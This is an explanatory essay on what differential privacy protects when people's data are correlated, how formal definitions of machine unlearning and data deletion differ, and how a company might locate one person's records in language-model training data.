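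Liu and colleagues also tested an attack on data from Gowalla, a social network on which people shared their locations. They used 6,969 users around New York, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with 98,802 check-ins and 47,502 friendships between them. Each user's record listed the six places they visited most. A program clustered users with similar habits and published the centre of each cluster with DP noise. Friends tended to visit places near one another. An attacker who knew some of the friendships and some of the other records could infer more about a user's location than one who knew every other record but ignored the friendships.

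This is good evidence that friends' data can reveal where a person goes, but it doesn't show how much of the leak comes from the published centres. Frank McSherry, one of DP's inventors, questioned the results in the comments on *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, the blog post in which Liu and colleagues announced the paper. Changchang Liu replied that an attacker who knows the relationships gains information even when ε is 0. But at ε = 0 the published result doesn't depend on the data, so anything the attacker infers must come from what they already knew about the friends. The attack's score therefore includes some information that the release did not reveal.

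McSherry's main objection was that DP doesn't assume people's data are independent. However closely the data are related, a person's participation still won't be what causes a disclosure. He suggested that Liu and colleagues instead say that DP conceals the data "from" each individual but not the data "about" each individual. A secret is in the second category if the person can no longer keep it by withholding their own data. Prateek Mittal, who wrote the paper with Liu and Supriyo Chakraborty, pointed out that removing one's own genetic data may not keep it secret if a close relative is in the database. McSherry agreed, but replied that "your genomic information is not *your* secret".

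He also doubted that protecting the second category should count as privacy. According to Tschantz and colleagues, he called this protection "forgettability" in a separate post, after the EU's right to be forgotten, and argued that preventing such inferences would also prevent scientific progress. He challenged his critics to explain why it was a form of privacy. Tschantz and colleagues knew of no explicit response when they revised their paper in 2019.

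Mittal accepted the distinction but thought the second category was more common in social, communication and genetic data. He warned that engineers apply DP to such data without considering the difference, so users may not get the protection they expect.

McSherry is right about the mathematics. The calculation that produces $e^{1.5\varepsilon}$ is correct, but it limits what an attacker can infer about a person, and differential privacy never promised that limit. Mittal is also right about what people expect, since someone who hears that a model protects their privacy will probably assume that it won't reveal their illness, whoever supplied the information.

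The distinction between information from a person and information about them doesn't quite describe what differential privacy (DP) protects. Alice's address in the club's minutes is about her but came from somebody else, and DP still covers it fully because only one unit contains it.

### The difference between an effect and a clue

Tschantz and colleagues trace the disagreement to two meanings of "change". In their example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease, which publishes its result with DP. Let $D$ be Ada's entry in the survey and $O$ the published result. DP guarantees that

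$$\Pr[O = o \mid do(D = d)] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[O = o \mid do(D = d')]$$

where $do(D = d)$ means that somebody sets Ada's entry to $d$ and leaves everything else as it was. This holds no matter how similar Ada and Byron are. Without the "do", the formula is about learning that Ada's entry is $d$, which is also a clue to Byron's entry, and the inequality can fail.

The table shows the limits for ε = 0.1.

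| Change | Entries in the survey affected | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters Ada's entry | Ada's | 1.105 |
| Somebody alters Byron's genes | Byron's | 1.105 |
| Ada had different genes from birth | Ada's, and Byron's through inheritance | 1.22 |
| Somebody learns what Byron's genes are | None, but this is a clue to both entries | 1.22 |

Altering Byron's genes wouldn't change his mother's, but learning about his genes reveals something about hers. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much an entry affects the result, but an entry with a small effect can still be strongly correlated with the result. Tschantz and colleagues describe this as the other side of the maxim that correlation doesn't imply causation.

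The causal reading also makes the "No Free Lunch" demand more precise. One could limit how much Bob's joining the network, including all the introductions he makes, affects what the network publishes. This would still require an estimate of how many friendships he causes, and a high estimate would mean adding a lot of noise. But people could then argue about the estimate instead of about whether DP makes hidden assumptions.

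Causal definitions can fail if they cover only the datasets that are likely to occur. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a database in which every record appears three times. A program checks each set of three copies, corrects any copy that differs from the other two, and publishes everything. Altering one record doesn't change the output, so the program gets a perfect score on a causal test with this data, even though it reveals the whole database. The three records about Alice's move to Lisbon each had a leave-one-out effect of 0 for the same reason. The program does not satisfy ordinary DP, whose guarantee must hold for every possible dataset, including those without copies.

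### How much an attacker can infer

The full version of *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) goes back to Dalenius's comparison of beliefs before and after a release, but specifies what the attacker believes beforehand. Let $x$ be 1 if Alice has some trait and 0 if she doesn't. A release $O$ has inferential privacy $\nu$ for her if

$$\frac{\Pr[x=1 \mid O]}{\Pr[x=0 \mid O]} \le e^{\nu}\, \frac{\Pr[x=1]}{\Pr[x=0]}$$

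and the same holds with 1 and 0 exchanged. In words, seeing the release can change the odds that Alice has the trait by a factor of at most $e^{\nu}$.

If everyone's data are independent, an ε-DP release has $\nu = \varepsilon$ under the replacement adjacency that Ghosh and Kleinberg use. Other people's records then contain no clues about Alice, so only her own record can change an attacker's odds. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who was 50% confident of a claim about Alice could become at most 52.5% confident.

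The two guarantees differ when people resemble each other. Ghosh and Kleinberg imagine a woman called Athena whose identical twin always has the same data. Either both have the trait or neither does, so switching between these cases changes two records. Each change allows a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $\nu$ can be $2\varepsilon$, and an attacker who was 50% sure that Athena has the trait could become 55% sure. With $n$ identical people in the data, $\nu$ can be $n\varepsilon$, and with 40 the attacker could become 98% sure. The arithmetic is the same as group privacy for Alice's 40 posts, but here the records belong to 40 people.

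Data from people who aren't relatives can also reveal something about a person. Suppose an attacker knows that either 90% or 10% of the 1,000 people in Alice's town take the 7:40 train, and considers both equally likely. The attacker then starts with a 50% chance that Alice takes it. The town publishes the number of passengers with DP noise at ε = 0.1, which has an average size of 10, small enough to easily tell 900 passengers from 100. If the published number is close to 900, the attacker raises Alice's chance to 90%, so the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1. Her own record can raise the odds further by a factor of at most 1.105, which takes the chance from 90% to about 91%, so almost everything the attacker has learned about Alice comes from other people's records.

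Between independence and identical data, the outcome depends on how strongly people's data are related. Ghosh and Kleinberg measure one person's influence on another as half the logarithm of the largest factor by which changing the first person's data can change the probabilities for the second, when everyone else's data are known. If the influences on each person add up to no more than $1 - \delta$, and everyone has the same ε, then

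$$\nu \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With ε = 0.1, a total influence of 0.5 limits $\nu$ to at most 0.4, a factor of 1.5. A total influence of 0.9 allows $\nu$ to be as high as 2, a factor of 7.4. The limit grows without bound as the total approaches 1.

This is more than a weakness of the proof, because a slight increase in ε or in the strength of the correlations can cause a sudden jump in what an attacker can infer. The mathematics is closely related to the physics of magnets, whose behaviour can change abruptly at a certain temperature. When people's traits tend to go together, even an ordinary count with added noise reaches the worst case, revealing as much as any other DP method with the same ε.

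Published facts can also link one person's data to other people's. The blog post *Differential Privacy and Publicly Known Constraints* describes a company that once published the exact differences between the numbers of employees at its salary levels and now publishes the number at each level with DP noise. Because the differences are known, each noisy number provides another estimate of how many people are at Alice's level, and averaging the estimates cancels most of the noise. With ε = 1, just over 30 levels are enough to get the exact number about 95% of the time. An attacker who knows everyone else's salary level can then work out Alice's.

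Leaving Alice out of the new release wouldn't help, because the numbers for the other levels are enough to infer her level. The leak came from the earlier, exact release. An attacker who knows everyone else's level could have found Alice's from the differences alone. DP training also can't repair such a leak for an AI developer if someone else has already published the exact figures.

### Friends, relatives and neighbours

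The sociologist Karen Levy and Solon Barocas use the term "privacy dependencies" for the ways one person's privacy depends on other people. Ghosh and Kleinberg describe earlier work in which Levy and danah boyd distinguished connections that people declare, such as friendships on a social network, from biological connections and those that show in people's behaviour. Alice's resemblance to her neighbours belongs in a separate category because it doesn't require a connection to any particular neighbour.

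| Connection | Example | Where the information is | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | A friend uploads an address book with Alice's number | In one or a few records | Deleting those records |
| Behavioural | Her friends' check-ins suggest which cafés she visits | In many records, each a weak clue | Deleting the data of many friends |
| Biological | Erin's genetic record | In one record for each relative who takes part | Deleting each relative's record |
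| Shared population | Most people in her town take the 7:40 train | In the records of hundreds of residents | Deleting most residents' records about trains |

A company can also combine several friends' address books into a profile of somebody who never opened an account, often called a shadow profile. Under the account boundary, all these entries would count as the friends' data. The mention boundary covers the entries because they contain the person's name or number, but it doesn't help with the other three rows.

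Erin's record is unusual because it alone can reveal a great deal about Alice, whom it doesn't mention. Suppose one person in 1,000 carries a certain genetic variant, and people inherit it from one parent. If Erin's record shows that she carries it, the chance that Alice does too is about one in two. A model that reproduced the record would therefore raise the estimated odds for Alice by a factor of about 1,000. Deleting Erin's record would prevent this, but deleting Alice's own 60 records would not.

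DP would protect Alice here without anyone having to decide whose record it is. If the model trains on Erin's record with ε = 0.1 under replacement adjacency, and no other relative takes part, the model can raise Alice's chance by a factor of at most 1.105, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000. The protection weakens as more relatives take part. With 20 relatives in the data, the factor could be as high as 7.4, and the chance about 7 in 1,000.

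Without differential privacy (DP), somebody has to decide whether Alice may have her sister Erin's record removed. McSherry called this "a fun ethical question", and the EU's data protection authorities left it open in 2004. Alice can't change her genes, so a disclosure by Erin affects her for life. But if Alice has a veto, so do their parents and perhaps their cousins, and Erin might be unable to contribute to research on her own illness. DP seems better than a veto because it lets Erin take part and limits what her record reveals about either sister. A developer who trains on genetic records without DP has much less reason to dismiss Alice's request.

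No removal request from Alice would change what the model has learned about her town. If 5% of the residents, no different from the rest, had all their records removed, 855 of the remaining 950 would still take the 7:40 train, the same 90% as before. DP wouldn't hide the pattern either, since it allows a model to learn what many records have in common. Hiding it would mean leaving out most of the town's records about trains, including those of people who want to contribute. Alice has a better chance of controlling how others use the pattern, since an insurer's estimate about her is probably her personal data and she can challenge it under the GDPR.

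## What different removal guarantees promise

Suppose Alice posts about her move to Lisbon on a public website, Dave reposts it, and the company that runs the site trains a chatbot on everything its users have posted. Alice then asks the company to delete her post and remove it from the model. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of successful removal, which differ in the situations they compare, what an observer may examine, and which data count as Alice's.

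### Exact removal and SISA

Let $M$ be the training procedure, $D$ the company's data and $F$ the forget set, which here contains only Alice's post. $U$ is the procedure that removes $F$ from the finished model. Removal meets the retraining standard exactly if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(M(D), D, F) \in S] = \Pr[M(D \setminus F) \in S]$$

The right-hand side describes retraining from scratch, here with Dave's repost still in the data.

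The observer in this definition usually sees only the model after removal. Someone who also kept the old model could compare the two and perhaps work out what Alice had deleted. For instance, if nobody had copied her post, Lisbon might appear in the old model's output but not the new model's.

The best-known exact method is SISA, from *Machine Unlearning* by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021). Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, summarise how it works:

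1. The company divides its records into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each.
2. Within a shard, the program adds the records in slices and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model so far, along the way.
3. The finished system combines the models' predictions, for example by a vote.
4. When Alice asks for removal, the company finds the shard with her post, returns to the last checkpoint before the post's slice, and retrains from there without it.

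With 100 shards of equal size, removing one post means repeating at most about 1% of the training. But the checkpoints take up a lot of storage, and each model learns from only a small part of the data, which can make the whole system less accurate.

The savings also depend on how the company assigns records to shards. If Alice wants all 40 of her posts removed and they are spread at random over 100 shards, the removal affects about 33 shards on average. If the company puts everything from one account into the same shard, the removal affects only one. So the company benefits from choosing an attribution rule before training. Even then, Dave's repost would probably be in another shard, whose model would still contain Alice's news.

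### Certified removal

Exact removal is too expensive for many models, so certified removal requires only that the two sides of the equation be close:

$$\Pr[U(M(D), D, F) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. The inequality looks like differential privacy (DP) but promises something different. DP requires the original model to be close to one trained without Alice's post. Certified removal lets the original model depend heavily on her post, as long as the company can correct this when she asks.

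Suppose that 80% of models trained without Alice's post can still state that she is moving to Lisbon, because they learned it from Dave's repost. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the model after certified removal must have a 77.9% to 81.9% chance of being able to state it. The certificate therefore guarantees that Alice's news will probably remain in the model. A company that suppressed the news completely would violate the definition, even though Alice might prefer that.

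In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo, Goldstein and colleagues developed such a method for linear models. It estimates how removing the record would change the weights, much as an influence function does, and applies that change. Random noise added during training hides the remaining error.

According to Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, many certified methods work only if the error surface is bowl-shaped, which rules out neural networks. Some newer methods do cover them. One fine-tunes the model on the remaining data while clipping and adding noise, but the model can become noticeably less accurate as the number of weights grows.

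### Deletion-as-confidentiality

The retraining standard does not cover the company's databases or what other people have already seen. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, proposed a definition that covers both, which later researchers named deletion-as-confidentiality.

It compares two worlds. In the real world, Alice sends data to the company and later has them all deleted. In the ideal world, she never sends anything. An observer examines the company's memory after the deletion, together with everything that other people have exchanged with the company. Let $(s, v)$ be the memory and these exchanges in the real world, and $(s_0, v_0)$ the same in the ideal world. The company complies if every test $T$ that an observer might apply satisfies

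$$\bigl|\Pr[T(s, v) = 1] - \Pr[T(s_0, v_0) = 1]\bigr| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

The company fails this test as soon as Dave reads Alice's post, before he copies anything. In the real world, the website has shown Dave a post about Lisbon, but in the ideal world that post never existed. Deleting Alice's post, Dave's repost and the whole model afterwards wouldn't change what Dave has seen, so no public website can satisfy this definition.

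Garg and colleagues included what other people see because a company that passes data on can no longer ensure the data is deleted. They also offer a conditional version for companies, such as a small storage firm renting space from a larger one, that share data only with others who delete it on request. This version doesn't cover sharing data with Dave, since nobody can make him forget what he read.

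The definition works well for private storage, where it is stricter than one might expect. Marking a file as "deleted" in the database doesn't satisfy it, and neither does leaving a gap in memory that reveals the file's size. Garg and colleagues recommend history-independent data structures, whose layout in memory depends only on their present contents. The company also has to check who is making each request, or somebody else could look up or delete Alice's file.

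Alice's data are whatever she herself sent to the company. The definition assumes that she tells nobody else anything that could reach the company. If she phones Dave about Lisbon and he posts the news, the definition doesn't apply. Garg and colleagues made this assumption because a company can't reasonably be expected to find information about her that arrives under another name. In one of their examples, a user sends her name, receives a scrambled version, stores that as a separate item and then deletes only her name. The company has no way of knowing the two are connected.

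### Simulatable deletion

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that deletion and secrecy are separate matters. They describe a service that tells every user whether it stores an odd or even number of records. If Alice has a record stored when Dave uses the service, he gets a different answer than he would have without it. Revealing this one bit violates deletion-as-confidentiality, even if the service later erases her record perfectly.

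Their alternative, first published in 2021 and now known as simulatable deletion, doesn't need a world without Alice. It requires that a program called a simulator, $\text{Sim}$, can reconstruct the company's memory after deletion, $s$, from other people's exchanges with the company, $v$. More precisely, $(\text{Sim}(v), v)$ must be practically indistinguishable from $(s, v)$. The company may therefore remember something about Alice only if other people's exchanges with it already contain that information.

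Dave's repost can stay because it is his own message. Alice's original may be able to stay too, which is a problem. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* that if the website records who has read each post, it never has to delete a post that someone has read. The simulator can take the text from the reader's side of the exchange. If the website doesn't keep such records, it does have to delete her post, because otherwise the company's memory would depend on whether anybody had read it.

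The same weakness is serious for models with public weights. Once a company publishes the weights, they are part of what everybody has seen, so the simulator can copy them. The company then satisfies the definition without changing the model.

Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge that a company could comply trivially, for example by sending its entire memory to every user. They say they want to help honest companies check their systems, not catch dishonest ones. But an honest company that publishes its weights for good reasons would also learn nothing from this test about whether it had removed Alice's post.

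They also point out that a formal definition, including Garg and colleagues', can cover only data that the requester can show to be hers. This excludes intimate pictures that somebody else uploaded without consent, although such cases are among the main reasons for having a right to be forgotten. It also excludes Bob's photo of himself and Alice, because Bob sent it.

### Deletion-as-control and Dave's copy

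Cohen, Smith and colleagues wanted a definition that lets people use Alice's post freely until she deletes it, but then requires the company to delete it too. Under deletion-as-control, the company's memory after the deletion must have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve Alice.

In the real world, Alice posts something, Dave reposts it, and Alice requests deletion. The hypothetical world used for comparison leaves Alice out but replays word for word every message that Dave and others sent to the company. Dave therefore still sends his repost, even though there was never a post for him to copy.

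Let $q$ be the messages from everybody except Alice, $R$ the random choices the company's software made, and $s$ its memory after the deletion. There must be a way to draw alternative random choices $R'$ such that

$$R' \approx_{\varepsilon,\delta} R \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr[C(q; R') = s] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $C(q; R')$ is the memory the company would have ended up with from the messages $q$ and the choices $R'$. The symbol $\approx_{\varepsilon,\delta}$ means that the two distributions are as close as the inequality in DP requires. The formula thus demands that the same memory could have arisen without Alice, through random choices that were about equally likely.

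A toy example from Cohen, Smith and colleagues shows why the random choices matter. A service starts with a secret random string and flips each bit where a message has a 1. If it starts with 0110, Alice sends 0011 and Dave sends 1000, it ends up with 1101. It would have the same string if it had started with 0101 and received only Dave's message, and both starting strings were equally likely. The service can therefore ignore Alice's deletion request and still comply perfectly, because nothing in its memory indicates that she sent a message.

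On an ordinary website, the company does have to delete Alice's post, because without her the database would contain Dave's repost but not her original. It can't justify keeping the post by saying that Dave has read it, though simulatable deletion sometimes allows this.

Dave's copy can stay because the comparison holds his messages fixed. Cohen, Smith and colleagues consider this unavoidable if people may use Alice's data before she deletes it. Otherwise the company would have to work out what Dave would have posted if he had never seen her post, which it can't know.

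The definition requires the company to keep Dave's repost of Alice's message. If Alice's request also deleted the repost, the database would lack a message that it would contain in the hypothetical world, and that absence would be a trace of Alice. To delete the repost, the company would have to count it as one of Alice's messages before making the comparison. The definition doesn't provide for this because it identifies Alice by the connection she uses to communicate with the company, which in practice means her account.

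| Guarantee | What it compares | What counts as Alice's | What happens to the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining standard | The model after removal and a model trained without the forget set | Whatever the company puts in the forget set | If this is only the original, the comparison model still learns from Dave's repost |
| Certified removal | The same, within ε and δ | The same | The same |
| Deletion-as-confidentiality | Company memory and other people's view, with Alice and without her | Everything she sent | The company fails once Dave reads the original |
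| Simulatable deletion | Company memory and a reconstruction from other people's view | Everything she sent | The repost may stay, and sometimes the original too |
| Deletion-as-control | Company memory and a run without Alice that repeats Dave's messages | Everything she sent | The company deletes the original and keeps the repost |

Deletion-as-control has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It ignores how much effort it takes to find information. Google, for example, removes certain results only from searches for a person's name, which makes them harder to find without hiding them completely. A violation of the definition also doesn't correspond to a specific attack, so the harm is less clear than it is with deletion-as-confidentiality.

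### Differential privacy as removal in advance

If a model would have come out almost the same without Alice's data, it contains little of her contribution to remove. Cohen, Smith and colleagues proved that a company can satisfy deletion-as-control by collecting data, training a model on them with $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP, deleting the data and ignoring all later deletion requests. Deletion-as-control requires that training without Alice could have produced the same model through random choices that were about equally likely, and DP guarantees this.

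This is a big practical advantage because the company never has to retrain the model or find Alice's influence on it. The company must still delete the stored data. If it wants to keep the other users' posts for its next model, it has to remove Alice's when she asks.

The privacy unit also has to match the request. If the guarantee applies to each account, the company can ignore a request to remove everything Alice posted. If it applies to each post, only the weaker protection of group privacy covers that request. The same is true under a guarantee for each account if the request also includes Dave's repost, because it then involves two accounts.

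The guarantee is weaker for a group of removal requests than for a single one. If 100 people ask for removal and ε = 0.1 for each account, each person keeps that protection, but ε for the group is 10. Training may then be up to about 22,000 times as likely to produce a given model with all 100 accounts as without them.

A simple statistic illustrates the difference from retraining. Suppose a company publishes its number of users, 1,000, with DP noise of average size 10. Then every user leaves and asks for removal. The company can leave the published number at about 1,000 and still satisfy deletion-as-control for each person. Under the retraining standard, it would have to publish a number close to zero. Similarly, a DP model could remain fully useful after everyone whose data trained it had asked to be removed.

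The result for a single model doesn't automatically cover a company that updates its model every month. If Alice's posts contribute to 12 separately trained models with ε = 0.1 each, the simplest calculation gives a total of ε = 1.2. Cohen, Smith and colleagues also cover companies that keep updating a model, but these companies need a stronger form of DP, which limits what someone could learn from all the published models and one look at the company's internal memory.

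Some people will feel that a company that ignores a request hasn't honoured it. If Alice wants her data to have no noticeable effect, DP has already given her that, but it doesn't help if she thinks the company should not profit from data it had no right to use. Cohen, Smith and colleagues agree that DP should be no defence when a regulator orders a company to give up a model built on improperly obtained data. The US Federal Trade Commission first used this remedy in a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum.

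### How many deletions a method can absorb

A removal procedure that responds to requests can handle more of them than DP can, because it takes the records to be removed as input. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) measures this by deletion capacity, the largest number of records that a method can remove while the model's expected error on new data stays within a fixed margin of the best achievable.

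For models with a bowl-shaped error surface, trained on $n$ records and with $d$ weights, differential privacy (DP) alone guarantees that roughly $n/\sqrt{d}$ records can be deleted, whereas a method designed for removal raises this to roughly $n/d^{1/4}$. With a million records and 10,000 weights, and ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 deletions for DP and 100,000 for the removal method. If 5% of people objected and each had contributed one record, that would mean 50,000 deletions, which only the removal method could handle.

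One removal method needs only a compact summary of the training data, so a company could use it after deleting most of that data. But its guarantee doesn't apply to large neural networks.

### Requests that depend on earlier outputs

Many proofs about removal assume that people decide on their requests without looking at the model. But Alice may well ask for removal because the chatbot has just told somebody about Lisbon. Such requests can break a guarantee that would otherwise hold.

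For example, suppose the company uses SISA and assigns users to 100 shards at random, and the published model reveals who is in the first shard. If everyone in that shard requests deletion, the remaining users will occupy only the other 99, whereas fresh training would have spread them over all 100. The model after removal is then clearly distinguishable from a retrained one, although the company followed the procedure correctly.

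In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), Gupta, Jung and colleagues showed that such failures can occur in practice and proposed a remedy. The company uses differential privacy to hide its own random choices, such as the assignment to shards, rather than to protect users' data. This limits how much people's requests can depend on those choices.

Even exact retraining can reveal what a deleted record said. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who reads Alice's post and then has her record deleted, along with Bob's if the post mentions Bob or Charlie's if it doesn't. The company can retrain perfectly without both records, but anyone who knows this plan can tell whether Alice mentioned Bob by seeing whether Bob's or Charlie's record is missing.

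Chourasia and Shah (2023) proposed a definition to prevent this. It requires that, whatever strategy determines the requests, the company's output after a deletion can be reproduced, at least approximately, from all the original data except the deleted record. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues object that this rules out even a public bulletin board. They add that the definition checks each output separately, so two outputs can be harmless individually but reveal a deleted record together. For example, a company could publish a random string and later publish the same string with bits flipped according to Alice's record. Each string looks random, but comparing them reveals the record.

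### Can anyone tell from the weights?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that one can't define removal by looking at a model's weights. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Approximate removal aims for weights close to those of a model trained without the record.
2. Training with the record and training without it can lead to the same weights, or nearly the same.
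3. A company could therefore leave the model unchanged and claim that it had removed the record.
4. So removal is well defined only as a property of the procedure that the company used, and an auditor has to check that procedure.

They support the second premise by showing how to forge a training history. For a batch containing Alice's post, there is often another batch without it that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. Replacing every such batch gives a plausible history in which the company never used her post.

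Cohen, Smith and colleagues argue that a definition of removal can be sound even if it lets a company do nothing when someone asks to have their data removed. If differential privacy has already limited that person's effect on the model, doing nothing is the correct response.

This reply seems right about the definitions, but it doesn't solve the problem of evidence. Certified removal already compares how likely each model is under two procedures, so a match between two particular sets of weights doesn't satisfy it. Suppose a "model" is the average age of three people aged 30, 40 and 50. Removing the 40-year-old leaves the average at 40, so the company is right not to change it. But "never change the average" is a bad removal procedure, because removing the 50-year-old should lower the average to 35.

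Thudi and colleagues are therefore right that removal is a property of the procedure and that Alice can't verify it from the finished model. Garg and colleagues similarly point out that a dishonest company can always keep a secret copy of stored data. Alice can rely on any of these guarantees only if somebody can inspect the company's data and software.

Because of the objection, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues apply the guarantee to the training data instead of the weights. In their scheme, a company trains a base model on data protected by DP or a form of anonymisation, then fine-tunes a copy on the original data for everyday use. When Alice requests removal, the company goes back to the base model and fine-tunes a new copy on the original data without her post. This takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, and her original post can affect the new model only through the protected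 data. An auditor would still have to check that the company went back to the base model.

### Harm to people who did not ask for deletion

Aloni Cohen helped develop deletion-as-control. In 2026, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues challenged it and every other definition that perfect retraining satisfies, showing that retraining after Alice's request can expose somebody else.

Their simplest example is a median. Suppose five people report their incomes, in thousands of euros, and a company publishes the median:

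$$20,\; 25,\; \mathbf{30},\; 40,\; 50$$

Alice earns 50. When she has her entry deleted, four are left, and the company publishes the lower of the two middle incomes, 25. This is the exact income of someone who made no deletion request. Having her own entry deleted lets Alice learn this income, which the first median did not reveal.

One could reply that an exact median is a bad thing to publish if incomes are secret, since the first release had already exposed the person who earns 30. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues concede that the example is open to this objection, so they prove a stronger result. Informally, there is a task with these two properties:

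- An algorithm with DP can solve the task once, for any dataset, with a high probability of success.
- If an algorithm has to solve the task again after every deletion, an attacker who controls very few of the records can reconstruct almost all the others by having their own records deleted one by one.

"Very few" means a number that has to grow with the size of the dataset, but can grow as slowly as one likes. (The DP guarantee in this version has a larger δ than is usual. With a smaller δ, the attacker needs more records.)

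The attack uses dummy records that belong to the attacker. The number of dummies in the dataset determines which batch of questions about the other records the algorithm must answer. Answering one batch approximately is safe. But each time the attacker deletes some dummies, the algorithm must answer a new batch, and the combined answers are enough to reconstruct the data.

Nobody would set this task in practice, so the theorem shows what the retraining standard permits rather than what usually happens. A simulation in the same paper is closer to ordinary data analysis. A program sorted numbers into two clusters and published the average of each, repeating both steps from scratch after every deletion. By deleting numbers at one end, an attacker could shift someone else's number into the other cluster and then calculate that number from the changed averages. The attack worked several times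 during the simulation.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose an additional requirement, which they call being undeleted-safe. Let $z_0$ be the first published result, $y_1, \dots, y_k$ the deleted records, and $z_1, \dots, z_k$ the results published after each deletion. There must be a simulator such that

$$\text{Sim}(z_0, y_1, \dots, y_k) \approx (z_0, z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

Under this guarantee, anyone who knows the first result and the deleted records could have produced all the later results, so the later results reveal nothing new about the people who stayed. Stronger versions cover attackers who choose what to delete as they go.

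The exact median fails this test, because nobody can work out the new median of 25 from the old median of 30 and Alice's income of 50. An exact sum passes, because anyone who knows that the five incomes add up to 165 and that Alice's was 50 can calculate the new total of 115. A public bulletin board also passes, since anyone who saw the board and knows which post Alice deleted can tell what is left.

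Retraining a language model from scratch would probably fail to meet this guarantee, because nobody could calculate the new weights from the old ones and Alice's post. That doesn't mean the new model exposes anyone. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues also have a version of the guarantee that permits a limited additional leak, such as a result published with differential privacy.

The new requirement can't replace the other definitions, because a company could meet it by publishing the median once and ignoring every removal request. It works better as a second condition alongside the retraining standard, and some methods meet both. For example, a company can publish the sum of the incomes with DP noise and subtract Alice's exact income when she leaves. The result has the same distribution as a new noisy sum without her, and it reveals nothing more about the others.

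This method exposes Alice. Anyone who compares the two published sums can see that they differ by 50, her income. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues accept this because she can weigh the risk before she makes the request. Few people who ask a company to delete their data are likely to know about this risk.

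## Finding a person's records, and suppressing what the model says about them

Alice's request contains her name and perhaps a username and a photo. Somebody has to turn this into a forget set before the company can apply any removal guarantee. The company can search its training data by account, name, wording or face. An account search works well on Alice's own platform, but a dataset scraped from the web often has no usernames, and the other searches all make mistakes.

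The company can also skip the search and change the model so that it no longer gives out information about Alice, whatever the source. This avoids many of the search errors, but it isn't the same as removing the influence of her records.

### Names, nicknames and pronouns

A search for "Alice Brown" also finds pages about other people with that name. Adding her town to the search excludes most of those pages, but also any page about her that doesn't mention the town.

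A name alone is a poor way to identify whose information to suppress, as ChatGPT users saw in late 2024. The chatbot ended any conversation in which the user's prompt contained "David Mayer", as 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported. A professor who had died by then had that name. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a theory that OpenAI blocked it because a Chechen member of Islamic State had used it as an alias. When one user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, the chatbot refused to acknowledge it. OpenAI then lifted the block on this name, but several others still triggered the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

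Users could see the mistake because that block applied to conversations. If a developer instead deleted every training record containing the name David Mayer, other people with that name would probably never find out.

OpenAI now asks people to be more specific. According to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people covered by certain privacy laws may be able to have particular information kept out of ChatGPT's responses, for example because it is inaccurate, excessive or no longer appropriate. In principle, OpenAI could then block Alice's address without blocking her name.

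A name search also misses a lot. Suppose a friend of Alice's writes, "Ali's off to Lisbon in May. She hasn't told the club yet." A search for "Alice Brown" finds neither sentence, and adding "Ali" brings in everyone called Ali. The second sentence refers to her only as "she", so if the developer has put the two sentences in separate training records, nobody could tell from the second record whom it is about.

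A language model could judge whether each record is about Alice, which would catch many that refer to her by a nickname or pronoun. But it would have to read the entire collection, and it would need a description of her family, work and habits to recognise her. To provide that description, the company would have to compile the kind of file on her that Article 11 of the GDPR is meant to make unnecessary.

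### Near-copies and the claim that a model "was trained on this"

A search for the full text of Alice's post finds Dave's repost if he copied it exactly but misses it if he corrected a typo, so developers usually look for shorter matches. A common test counts a text as part of the training data if it shares at least one run of $n$ tokens with that data. The test misses edited copies if $n$ is large, and catches unrelated text that happens to use the same phrase if $n$ is small.

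No choice of $n$ worked well in an experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on about 34 billion tokens of web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the passage if the model produced the next 25 exactly. They recorded about 152,000 passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They deleted the recorded passages from the data and trained new models from scratch.

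After deletion of only the exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. Deleting every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages reduced the share to about 1%, but removed 31% of the training data.

The researchers searched for the source of some of the remaining completions and found near-copies every time. For example, a genealogy website uses the same text for every surname. After the deletion, a model could still continue the page about the McSweeney family, because it had learned the template and the prompt contained the name. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

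So the 40% is less alarming than it sounds. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with the open model OLMo 2 1B, also found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other standard text. Alice's post about Lisbon is not a template, but Dave's edited repost is a near-copy that an exact search would leave in the data.

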